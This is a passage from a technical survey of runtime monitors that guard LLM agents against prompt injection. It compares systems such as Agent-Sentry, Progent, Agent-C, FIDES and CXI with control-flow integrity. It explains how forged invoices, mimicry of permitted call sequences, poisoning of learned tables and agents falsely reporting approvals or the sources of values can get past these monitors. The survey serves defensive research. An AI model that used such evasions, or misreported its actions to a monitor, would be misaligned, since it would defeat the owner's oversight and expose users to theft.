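With Agent-Sentry, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did undefended. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks, in line with other reruns of it. The comparison probably favours Agent-Sentry, because its graphs came from runs of the same four agents in AgentDojo, whereas CaMeL learns nothing beforehand. The Agent-Sentry paper names GPT-4o as the model in one place and GPT-5-mini in others, so its figures are hard to compare with other results.

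A revised version of the paper changes the design and the test. It replaces the three graphs with a small trained classifier of 100 decision trees. The classifier's inputs are an action's position in the sequence and the source of each argument, such as the user's request or an untrusted email. If the classifier's result is uncertain, the system checks sensitive values against a list from earlier legitimate runs. The language model judges only the actions that neither step settles.

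For this version, Sequeira and colleagues divided 5,380 runs of seven agents into five parts and tested each part with a classifier trained on the other four. The system allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, and the judge decided only 3.1% of actions. With fixed rules instead of the classifier, the system allowed 89.3% and blocked 95.3%, and the judge decided 31.0%. These results are better evidence than the earlier ones because the test runs were not in the training data. However, the attack runs reuse a limited set of attack tasks from existing benchmarks, so an attack with a new goal may be harder to recognise.

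Much of the improvement probably comes from tracking the source of each argument. A planted instruction can imitate a normal order of calls, but in these attacks at least one value, such as an account number, must come from the untrusted text. The agent reports the source of each value, so this record is less reliable than a processor's record of its own jumps. Agent-Sentry therefore also searches the untrusted text for the values, in case the agent has reported a false source.

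An attack can still mimic a permitted sequence. Sequeira and colleagues give the example of a fake invoice that looks identical to a real one except for the attacker's account number. If the user has asked the agent to pay the invoice, the order of calls is normal, the values come from the expected file and the payment fits the request. They do not expect their judge to block such attacks reliably.

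Mimicry may be harder against an agent than against a Unix program in one respect. An attacker who has taken over a program can choose each operating-system call, while an attacker using prompt injection has to get the model to carry out the whole disguised sequence. But many harmful sequences need no disguise because they already look ordinary. For example, an agent that reads a file and then sends an email performs the same two actions whether the recipient is a colleague or an attacker.

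### How false refusals compound

As with AEGIS, a low rate of false refusals per step can interrupt many long runs. If a monitor wrongly refuses a fraction *p* of legitimate steps, and the errors are independent, a run of *n* steps finishes without a false refusal with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per step, about 40% of 50-step runs would have at least one false refusal, since 0.99^50 is about 0.6.

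| False refusals per step | 10-step runs that finish untouched | 50-step runs | 200-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.3% | 97% | 86% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The middle row matches the lowest per-step acceptance rate that Cho and colleagues measured, 99.7%. They note that agents take tens to hundreds of steps per task, so a table that accepts nearly every step could still interrupt a large share of long runs. For 99% of 200-step runs to finish without interruption, the monitor could wrongly refuse only about one step in 20,000.

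The same calculation applies to rates per run. AgentGuardian falsely refused at least one action in 10% of legitimate runs. If a monitor did so in 10% of ten-step runs, then at the same rate per step it would do so in about 41% of 50-step runs. A result from short benchmark tasks is therefore little help in estimating the rate for an agent that works for hours, unless the number of steps is also reported.

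Generic rules also flag legitimate runs, at a rate of 29.3% in an offline test, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, cited by *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). That rate is higher than those of the learned policies in AgentGuardian and Agent-Sentry, although the tests used different agents and tasks.

The errors of a learned table are correlated. A missing transition stops every run that needs it, and trying again gives the same result. Some users could therefore never finish a certain task, even though others would never notice the monitor. These errors are easier to fix because the same refused transition will appear repeatedly in the logs, and a person can examine it once and decide whether to add it to the table. This isn't possible with an unpredictable judge, which may refuse a request one day and allow it the next.

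However, adding transitions can undo some of the protection. Allowing the invoice agent to send an email straight after reading a file would do this. Each new transition applies to every task that uses the table, including tasks in which an attacker has planted text.

### When the model or its tools change

When a developer changes an ordinary program and recompiles it, the compiler produces a new control-flow graph along with the new code. No equivalent step produces a new table when an agent's owner replaces the model, so the table still describes the old agent until someone records more runs.

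The evidence on how much a new model matters is mixed. Cho and colleagues built one table from runs of four language models on the same customer-service tasks, and it accepted the runs of all four. This doesn't test the table on a new model, because all four had contributed runs. When the researchers built a separate table for each model, the tables shared 80 to 92% of their transitions. A table learned from one model would therefore probably fit most of another's behaviour, but the remaining transitions could cause many false refusals in long runs.

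When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the number of legitimate runs that failed because of model errors rose from 4 to 24 in the research assistant and from 2 to 13 in the IT application. Some of the smaller models' planning errors also entered the recorded runs, and the policies learned from those runs were worse.

Forrest and colleagues faced the same problem with sendmail. Their profiles were specific to a software version, its configuration and the way people used it. When they changed the operating system or the configuration, they resent the same standard messages and built a new profile. An agent's owner could likewise keep a fixed set of tasks and run them in a closed test environment before each update. A person would then need to review only the transitions missing from the old table. The tasks would have to include rare situations, such as illegible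 invoices and rejected payments, which a few dozen ordinary requests are unlikely to produce.

If a developer renames a tool or adds a new one, the table has no permitted transitions for it, so the monitor refuses every call to it until someone updates the table. A tool that keeps its name but gains new abilities is more dangerous, because the monitor doesn't detect the change. Suppose the invoice agent's email tool could send only short text messages when the owner recorded the runs, and an update lets it attach files. The order of actions stays the same, so the table still permits the call, even though it can now do more harm. The owner could detect such a change by storing a fingerprint of each tool's code and description with the table, and requiring a review whenever the fingerprint changes. This would not work for a tool that runs on another company's server, where the code can change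 without the owner's knowledge.

Updating the table automatically would save work, and Sequeira and colleagues propose periodically adding new runs to Agent-Sentry's graphs. But if the judge mistakes an attack for legitimate work and the run enters the benign graph, the monitor may allow the next similar attack without consulting the judge. An attacker could also send harmless requests beforehand to make an unusual sequence look common. AgentGuardian's designers assume that no misleading activity occurs while it learns, and they suggest excluding rare inputs or having staff review them. Requiring a minimum frequency would keep out a single attack, but it would also remove rare legitimate paths, which are already the main source of false refusals.

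## Writing rules that depend on earlier actions

The transition tables described so far check each action only against the one before it, which is not enough for some simple rules. For example, the owner of the invoice agent would probably want one approval for every payment, and no table of adjacent actions can enforce this.

### One approval, two payments

In one run, the invoice agent reads a file, gets the balance, asks for approval twice because there are two invoices, makes two payments, sends an email and stops. A second run is the same except that the agent asks for approval only once before making both payments. Every pair of adjacent actions in the second run also occurs in the first, so any table that permits the first run also permits the second.

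The owner could forbid consecutive payments and make the agent ask before each one, but then nobody could approve a batch of invoices together. The table would still allow a payment after the person had said no.

A counter solves both problems. It starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the person grants an approval. The monitor permits a payment only if the table allows the step and the counter is above 0. Each payment lowers the counter by 1.

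| Step | Accepted run | Counter | Refused run | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read file | 0 | Read file | 0 |
| 2 | Get balance | 0 | Get balance | 0 |
| 3 | Ask approval | 0 | Ask approval | 0 |
| 4 | Person grants it | 1 | Person grants it | 1 |
| 5 | Ask approval | 1 | Send money | 0 |
| 6 | Person grants it | 2 | Send money | Refused |
| 7 | Send money | 1 | | |
| 8 | Send money | 0 | | |
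| 9 | Send email | 0 | | |
| 10 | Stop | 0 | | |

If the person had said no at step 4, the counter would have stayed at 0 and the monitor would have blocked the first payment too.

Like the shadow stack, the payment counter keeps information about earlier actions, which a fixed set does not. The shadow stack must store whole return addresses in order because each return must go to a particular address. The counter needs to store only a number, as long as any approval can cover any payment.

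The monitor must test the counter and lower it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could both read a 1 and go through. Wu and colleagues tested this case with single-use permissions. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived together, and exactly one succeeded.

### Who reports the approval

The counter is only as reliable as the signal that raises it. If the model relayed the person's answer to the monitor, hidden text in an invoice could make the model report that a payment was approved when nobody had approved it. The answer should go from the approver to the monitor over a channel that the model cannot write to, such as a signed message from the approver's phone. The same principle protects a hardware shadow stack, whose entries come from the calls that the processor executes.

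In some agent systems, the model itself makes the earlier call that a rule requires. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose model calls a tool named `action_confirmed` to record that the customer has agreed to a change. The paper's rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier call to this tool. If the model wrongly concludes that the customer has agreed, its call still satisfies the rule.

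### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches the steps of a run and halts the run before a violation. He proved that every such rule is a safety property, meaning a rule that some bad event never happens. The proof rests on three limits of such a monitor:

- It sees only one run, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
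- It doesn't know whether the run will continue, so it cannot allow a violation in the hope that a later step will repair it.
- It can reject a run only after a finite number of steps.

The payment rule is a safety property because once the agent pays without a grant, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The rule "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because in any unfinished run the agent might still pay. Halting the agent would not enforce this rule, since it would prevent any remaining payments.

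A halting monitor also cannot enforce rules that compare different possible runs. Suppose the agent must not reveal whether the bank balance is high, but it sends a routine email at nine o'clock if the balance is high and at ten if it is low. The email at nine looks harmless unless you know that it would have gone out at ten with a low balance. A monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as no emails after the agent gets the balance, but this would also stop the confirmation emails.

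There are even some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program does not prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. It does if the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds.

Schneider also introduced a standard way to write enforceable rules, the security automaton. It consists of a set of states *Q*, a set of initial states *Q*₀, a set of input symbols *I* and a transition function δ. For each state and symbol, δ gives the set of states to which the automaton may move. If that set is empty, the monitor halts the run. In the payment rule, the states are the counter's possible values (0, 1, 2 and so on), the initial state is 0, and the symbols are *grant*, *pay* and *other*:

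```
δ(n, grant) = {n + 1}
δ(n, pay)   = {n − 1}   if n > 0
δ(0, pay)   = { }
δ(n, other) = {n}
```

The transition table for the invoice agent is another security automaton, with one state per row. The monitor can run both at once and halt the agent if either has no transition. An owner can therefore write several small rules, which are easier to understand than one large rule.

### Holding actions back

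*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then release them together once the series is complete, much as a database handles a transaction.

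One of their examples is a rule that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. A halting monitor cannot enforce this rule, because the first action would break it if the run ended there. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding every action until the audit arrives. Similarly, a monitor for the invoice agent could hold a payment until the agent requests the confirmation email. But if the agent never requested the email, the payment would never leave, so the supplier would still have no guarantee of being paid.

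Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any infinite renewal property, provided that software can decide whether a finite run obeys the rule and that doing nothing obeys it. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. The class includes every safety property and some rules that halting cannot enforce. It excludes the rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens, at least when the program can open several things. The program could always open the next file before closing the last one, so the monitor could never safely release the actions it is holding back.

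Holding actions back is difficult with an agent, which usually needs the result of one action to choose the next. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. The monitor may also lack the secret key needed to insert an action. Holding actions back suits those whose results the agent doesn't need immediately.

### Fitting the counter into a circuit

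The payment automaton has infinitely many states, but a circuit has a fixed amount of memory. A three-bit counter can hold the values 0 to 7, so the designer has to decide what happens when the count would go below 0 or above 7.

An ordinary three-bit counter wraps around. Subtracting 1 at 0 would produce 7 and allow seven payments that nobody approved, so the monitor must test for 0 before it subtracts. Adding 1 at 7 would return the counter to 0 and erase all the unused approvals, so the counter should stay at 7 when further grants arrive. The monitor then loses the extra approvals and may later refuse a legitimate payment, but it never permits an unapproved one. The low cap also means that a hijacked agent can exploit at most seven unused approvals. The monitor should reset the counter when a run ends, so that no approvals carry over to the next task.

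The last action has seven possible values and the counter has eight, so the combined machine has 56 states, few enough for a monitor like DExIE. Schneider expected that finite memory would not be a real restriction, because the policies in use at the time needed little storage.

### Languages for rules about single calls

A designer could build the payment counter by hand, but several research groups have developed general languages for agent rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule as a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A payment rule could look like this:

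```
rule @payment_needs_approval
trigger SendMoney
check !approval_left
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to send money, AgentSpec evaluates the check and applies the enforcement if the check is true. Besides stopping the agent, a rule can ask the user, run a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider. The language has no construct for counting or for referring to earlier actions. `approval_left` is an ordinary Python function that would have to contain the counter, so someone reading the rule would not see its most important part.

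Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For a household robot, they wrote rules against ten kinds of hazard, such as fire and breakage. The robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without the rules and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. The checks took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with average run times of about 10 seconds for the robot agent and 25 seconds for the code agent.

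The results for an agent that writes and runs code were less uniform. Wang and colleagues gave it 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of them. In another 58 cases, the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding those, the rules caught 91%, consistent with the paper's summary of "over 90%". But they flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing. The human reviewers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. Because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, the results are weak evidence about risks that nobody has described.

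*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), uses rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. For example:

```
forbid send_money when { 500 < amount },
fallback request user inspection
```

Progent blocks a call if any rule forbids it or if no rule allows it. A rule cannot refer to earlier calls, but the set of rules can change during a run. A language model writes the first set from the user's request and may propose changes after each tool result. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules permit nothing extra, Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise, the user must approve them, either directly or through a setting the user has chosen.

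This could limit the agent to one payment per approval if each approval added permission to pay and each payment removed it. But the language model has to propose the removal. If it doesn't, the permission stays in force and the agent can pay again, because the solver guarantees only that permissions do not grow without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the share dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The tests simulated a careless user who approves every expansion of permissions, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing and the low rates reflect the rules the model wrote. The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo expanded permissions, so a careful user would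 have had few requests to answer.

### Rules about whole sequences

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, lets a rule refer directly to earlier calls. The basic form, `before(A, condition, B, condition)`, lets the agent call tool A only if it has already called tool B. The conditions can compare the arguments of the two calls, use the earlier call's output, or look up facts such as who owns an order. Other forms require a later call or forbid a sequence of calls.

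By itself, `before` does not solve the payment problem. It requires at least one earlier approval for each payment, and two payments can rely on the same approval. Forbidding any second payment would be too strict, and the language has no counter. A developer could get around this by giving every approval a unique number, which the payment tool then takes as an argument:

```
before(send_money(id=i), True, approval(id=j), i == j) &&
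~sequence(send_money(id=i), True, send_money(id=j), i == j)
```

The first line requires an approval with the same number as the payment, and the second forbids two payments with the same number. Together they tie each payment to a particular approval, which a counter does not do. But Agent-C has to keep the whole history of the run, so its memory use grows with every call.

Agent-C checks a tool call as soon as the model generates it, before anything executes. It adds the call to the history and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, whose internal probabilities are available, it can go back to the point where the model chose the tool, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt.

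The check also applies when the model tries to end the run. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C can detect that a file is still open but cannot make the model close it. It ends such a run with an error, and its guarantee for complete runs covers only runs that end without an error. This agrees with Schneider's theorem, since Agent-C can prevent a bad step but cannot ensure a good one.

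Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. They used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each business, they added 17 tasks in which the customer tries to break the rules, for example by cancelling someone else's order. The results for the shop without and with Agent-C were as follows.

| Model | Ordinary tasks with no rule broken | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Harmful requests carried out |
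|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |

The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks a rule as written. The second column of results is more informative. The models completed more tasks with the monitor than without it, because a refusal gave them the chance to correct a mistake. But the monitor also made tasks take longer. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average instead of 333.

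Kamath and colleagues also translated the shop's rules into AgentSpec. With Qwen3-32B, the agent then followed the rules in 84.1% of the ordinary tasks and completed 37.4% of them. Part of the gap may come from the translation, since AgentSpec's predicates can contain any Python code.

ContrAgent, a newer system from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), translates rules about sequences of tool calls, including rules with arithmetic, into finite-state machines like the one in the circuit by Arora and colleagues. Checking a call this way is orders of magnitude faster than using a second model to judge it.

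### Who writes the rules and who notices a gap

A compiler derives the graph for CFI automatically, but an agent's owner has to think of each rule and keep it up to date. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each write permanent rules, in a fixed order of priority. Wang and colleagues needed 25 rules for the 750 code instructions and 12 for 250 risky robot tasks. One rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of those tasks, but new kinds of risk usually required new rules.

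Language models can write some of these rules. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the AgentSpec rules from a tenth of the test cases, the rules caught 87.3% of the risky code in the rest. The driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. For the robot rules, the paper reports a figure of 95.6%, but calls it the share of risky cases stopped in one place and precision in another, where it gives a recall of 71.0%. One rule was too narrow, protecting only the system files named in the examples, and another was so broad that it banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant.

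A benchmark can miss such errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C rules from the shop's policy document, and a small model completed exactly as many ordinary tasks with them as with the hand-written rules. But in one published pair of rules, the hand-written version lets the agent look up a customer's details only if that customer has logged in. The corresponding clause in Claude's version requires a successful login but accepts any customer's number. By itself, that clause would let one customer see another's details. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct, but they tested the generated rules only on ordinary tasks, in which nobody tried to see another customer's details.

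How people discover a missing rule depends on what the monitor does when no rule applies. Progent blocks the call, so a missing permission soon causes a false refusal that someone can report. AgentSpec and Agent-C allow the call, so a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until it causes harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are error-prone to write by hand.

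Schneider describes an omission that is harder to find. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, and some of these may be hidden deep in the system. He recommends analysing a rule's consequences with verification tools and running it on test cases. This is easy for the invoice agent because the combined machine has only 56 states and seven possible events (six actions and a grant). Software can check all 392 combinations for a payment without a grant.

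Written rules can catch programming mistakes that a compiler's graph would permit. If a programmer forgets the approval step, the graph contains a path straight to the payment, and CFI allows it. The payment rule would block it, because the rule comes from the owner's intentions rather than the code. But a rule can only protect against what its author considered. The payment rule would pass the check of all 392 combinations, even though it lets the agent send €50,000 after a single approval for a €50 invoice.

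## Checking arguments when a permitted sequence can still do harm

The payment rule counts approvals but doesn't check the amount or the recipient. An attacker who can change those two values doesn't need to change the order of the agent's actions. CFI has the same weakness in ordinary programs, where researchers have measured how much an attacker can do without leaving the control-flow graph.

### Attacks that never leave the graph

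*Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) tested attacks against the strictest fixed graph a program could have. Many earlier attacks on CFI had relied on unnecessary edges in the graph, so a defender could reply that a better graph would have stopped them. Under fully precise static CFI, a computed jump may follow an edge only if some benign run of the program uses it, and removing any more edges would break the program. Because nobody knows how to build such a graph, the researchers checked by hand that each computed jump in their attacks also occurs in normal use.

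The researchers examined six programs with known flaws: the web servers nginx and Apache, the file-sharing client smbclient, the network analyser Wireshark, the PDF viewer Xpdf and the MySQL database client. They assumed an attacker who can overwrite the program's data memory at one moment in the run, whereas Abadi and colleagues assumed one who can do so at any time. Powerful attacks remained possible on five of the six programs. On Apache, CFI prevented the attacker from using the known flaw to gain control of memory. The researchers could not reproduce the published exploits for Xpdf and MySQL, so they assumed the attacker had this control in those two programs.

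Without a shadow stack, an attacker who controlled memory could run arbitrary code in all six programs. Adding one prevented this in nginx, Xpdf and MySQL. In nginx, only the master process starts other programs, and no path in the graph leads to that code from the processes that handle requests. Smbclient, by contrast, carries out its user's commands on a file server, so an attacker who controls its memory can make it carry out any of those commands along permitted edges. Carlini and colleagues concluded that CFI protects such a program no better than a filter on operating-system calls. An agent with a shell is more like smbclient than nginx.

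Control-flow bending is any attack in which every jump follows a permitted edge, even if the run as a whole could never occur in normal use. A data-only attack is a special case in which the whole sequence of instructions is identical to that of some legitimate run and only the data differ. For example, an attacker could wait for a Wireshark user to click "save" on a recording and then change only the file name. Wireshark would execute the same instructions as in any other save but overwrite a file of the attacker's choice.

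Both kinds of attack have counterparts for the invoice agent. Making two payments after one approval is control-flow bending, because the transition table permits each step but the run as a whole is not legitimate. The counter stops it, much as a shadow stack stops an early return. The forged invoice that Sequeira and colleagues describe is a data-only attack. The agent takes the same actions as it would for a real invoice, but the account belongs to the attacker. A monitor that checks only the sequence of actions therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, however much history it stores.

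### Whether agents are more exposed than programs

A data-only attack on a program needs a memory error that the attacker can turn into control over the right piece of data. Defenders can therefore try to prevent the corruption, for example by checking every memory access against its bounds. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining CFI with protection for the data that reach powerful functions. An attacker can control the account number an invoice agent uses without corrupting memory, just by sending a document, because the agent's job is to take an account number from a document that a stranger wrote and pass it to the bank.

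Arguments also carry more of the meaning in an agent's actions than in a program's control flow. A program's control-flow graph may have thousands of edges, and the path through them reveals much about what the program is doing. But the invoice agent has only six action names, and "send email" covers sending both a receipt and a stolen contract. Even the full text of a call may not settle whether it is acceptable. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it, for what purpose and under what circumstances.

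In other respects, checking is easier for an agent's monitor. A CFI circuit receives addresses and cannot determine what value a variable in memory should hold. A monitor at the tool call receives a few named arguments in readable form, has far more time to check them, and can compare some of them with records the attacker cannot change. A company, for example, usually has its suppliers' account numbers already. A monitor may therefore do better with an account number or an amount than CFI can in a program, but the problem is worse for agents when the argument is free text or code, because no such record exists.

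### Limits and lists that fit in a circuit

The simplest check on an argument is a range limit. A circuit needs only one stored number and one comparison to block payments above €1,000. This caps the loss from a single payment, but an attacker can still request €999, and the owner needs another way to pay large invoices.

A format check on an international bank account number (IBAN) can test its length, which is at most 34 characters, and its two check digits, which catch typing errors. It doesn't stop an attacker, who supplies a real account in order to receive the money. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, measured the same weakness over 192 test cases, mainly about coding agents. Requiring each call to have the right fields and types stopped all use of malicious tools and let the legitimate calls through, but in every case a value that untrusted text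 had chosen without permission still reached execution.

A list of permitted values is more useful. Storing the IBANs of 500 suppliers takes 17,000 bytes, which is large compared with the payment monitor's 56 states but small for a memory chip. The monitor would block payment of the forged invoice without any information about where the account number came from. It would also block payment of a new supplier's first invoice until someone added the account through a channel the agent cannot use. An attacker can then target that person by writing to say that a supplier has changed banks.

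The monitor can also store what the person approved. Instead of raising a counter, the approver's phone would send the monitor the account and amount it displayed. The monitor would store the pair, allow only a payment that matches it exactly, and then delete it. Eight pending approvals, at 34 bytes for the account and eight for the amount, would take 336 bytes. This would prevent the agent from sending €50,000 after an approval for €50. The stored pair resembles a shadow stack more closely than the counter does, because it records the permitted value itself. The check doesn't help if the person approves the attacker's account number without recognising it, so the supplier list is still necessary.

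None of these checks works well for an email's body. A circuit can restrict the recipients and the length, but it cannot list the acceptable messages.

### Labels for where a value came from

A provenance check tests where a value came from instead of what it is. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data: an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read the data.

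When a value depends on several others, FIDES combines their labels cautiously. The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If the owner and the accountant may read the bank balance, and the accountant and the lawyer may read a contract, then only the accountant may read a summary of both. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for tool calls:

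1. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
2. A call may send a value only if everyone who will receive it is among the value's permitted readers.

The second rule does not stop planted text from influencing the agent, but it limits what the agent can leak.

Nobody can trace which words in a model's context influenced its reply, so the simplest version of the system gives the reply the combined labels of everything in the context. Once the agent reads one untrusted file, every later decision is untrusted. A small circuit could enforce this version of the integrity rule with one bit that becomes 1 when the agent reads untrusted data and stays 1 until the run ends. But the invoice agent always begins by reading an untrusted file, so the bit would block every payment.

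Like CaMeL, FIDES can keep untrusted results in variables that the planning model passes to tools without reading, and have an isolated model extract values from them. This avoids much of the loss, because the conversation stays trusted and each argument keeps its own label. A rule for sending messages can then require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body. If the planning model needs to know what a variable contains to choose its next step, it can open the variable, but this makes the conversation untrusted. A policy can make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

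Costa and colleagues tested these designs with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, one label for the conversation | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

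Travel is the exception because the policy let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent completed no fewer tasks under it, and because GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

For the security test, the researchers paired each task with every attack in its area. After they removed cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 attacks had succeeded against the unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them.

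That zero does not apply to the forged invoice. In these tests, the policy for `send_money` checked only whether the choice to call the tool was trusted and ignored the labels of the arguments. Suppose the user asks FIDES to pay a certain invoice. Without seeing any untrusted text, the model chooses to call `send_money` with a variable that holds the account number. The policy would allow the payment even if an attacker had written the number. The stricter first rule would refuse it, but it would also refuse the genuine invoice, as would a CaMeL policy that requires a trusted account number. A label records where a value came from, which is not enough to show whether the value is correct.

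Applying such a rule takes very little hardware. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a similar system with five trust levels, from tool descriptions at the bottom to the operator's instructions at the top, in which a value takes the lowest level among its sources. Three bits can store the level, and a comparator can test it against a minimum. Producing the right label is harder, because a circuit beside the tools receives the finished call but not the file, variable or extraction that led to it. The harness has to track these and attach the labels, so a compromised harness could mark the attacker's account number as trusted.

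### Turning an untrusted value into a permitted argument

Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), published in July 2026, lets an untrusted value through if trusted code has checked it for one specific purpose. A protected field is any part of a call that selects, authorises or changes its effect, such as the tool's name, the recipient or the approval status. A typed release is a value that trusted code has checked and approved for one such field. With *W* for text that an attacker could write, *X* for a protected field and *D* for an authorised typed release, the rule is:

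```
W may not determine X, unless W → D → X
```

Before an action runs, a component called the gate checks each protected field. It requires all of the following:

- The policy lists the field and says what kind of field it is.
- The record of what influenced the field is complete and up to date.
- Every influence is either trusted for this field or a typed release for this field.
- At least one of them authorises the actual value.
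- Any further checks on the value and the action succeed.

The gate blocks any call that fails a requirement. Untrusted text can influence a call even if none of it is copied into the call. For example, if a sentence in an invoice led the model to choose a tool, the gate treats that choice as untrusted, even if the tool's name came from a trusted list.

For the invoice agent, the owner could write a release for account numbers. Trusted code would look up the supplier in the company's records and issue the release only if the account number there matched the one on the invoice. The genuine invoice would pass and the forged one would fail, although both numbers came from untrusted files. Most of this protection comes from the supplier list, which a circuit could check without CXI. The gate adds protection against values that end up in the wrong place. For example, the agent may quote the word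 "approved" from an invoice in an email, but it cannot use that word to fill the approval field.

Shell commands and code changes need a different check, because a useful change may depend on an untrusted bug report at every stage. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires authorisation for the exact effect. For a code change, the authorisation covers the starting version of the project and the old and new contents of each file. For a shell command, it covers the arguments, the working folder and the limits on files and network access. Any alteration after the check invalidates the authorisation. CXI then guarantees that the executed effect is the one the trusted code accepted, but the owner still has to write code that can recognise an acceptable effect.

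In a test with 400 coding tasks, the agent completed 231 safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the system could not parse the model's output, 61 because the change received no authorisation, and 35 because the authorised change did not solve the task. No unauthorised field, effect or call reached execution. The same was true of the 204 actions that passed the full set of checks on AgentDojo. Santos-Grueiro wrote the policies used to judge these results, so they show that the gate enforces its rules but not that the rules are complete.

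A comparison of partial designs shows why CXI combines several checks. Checking only an approximation of argument provenance rejected 12 of 20 attack cases. Checking permissions for particular fields, without recording which had already been used, rejected 10. CXI rejected all 20 and allowed all six legitimate cases.

The policies take a lot of work. An audit covered 24 kinds of tool or other endpoint with 149 fields, of which 85 were protected. It found 18 gaps in the first version, nine of them serious, including payloads that the policy treated as plain data even though they could change behaviour. The author corrected the gaps before the final audit, but a company would have to repeat this work for its own tools.

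CXI does not fit in a small circuit because its gate depends on software that tracks influences, interprets commands and consults company records. Storage is not the obstacle, since the evidence for a call with four protected fields takes about 677 bytes. A circuit could still perform the last step if trusted software sent it a 32-byte cryptographic hash of the approved call. The circuit would hash the call that arrives and block it if the two hashes differed. The monitor by Arora and colleagues already compares hashes of a program's instructions in a similar way.

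### Harmless skills that are unsafe together

Checking each tool and argument separately can miss a danger that comes from combining them. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, studied this in skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and data that an agent loads when it needs them. They collected 13,598 skills that the ClawHub marketplace had reviewed and marked as clean.

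The tool KnotScryer builds a graph of how data could move between skills. It draws an edge from one skill to another only if the first skill's output suits the second's input, the agent can see that output, the agent can supply that input, and the skills' files contain evidence for this. It then searches for paths that take private or untrusted data to a forbidden operation, such as sending it to an outsider or running it as code. After two further checks, 612 chains remained.

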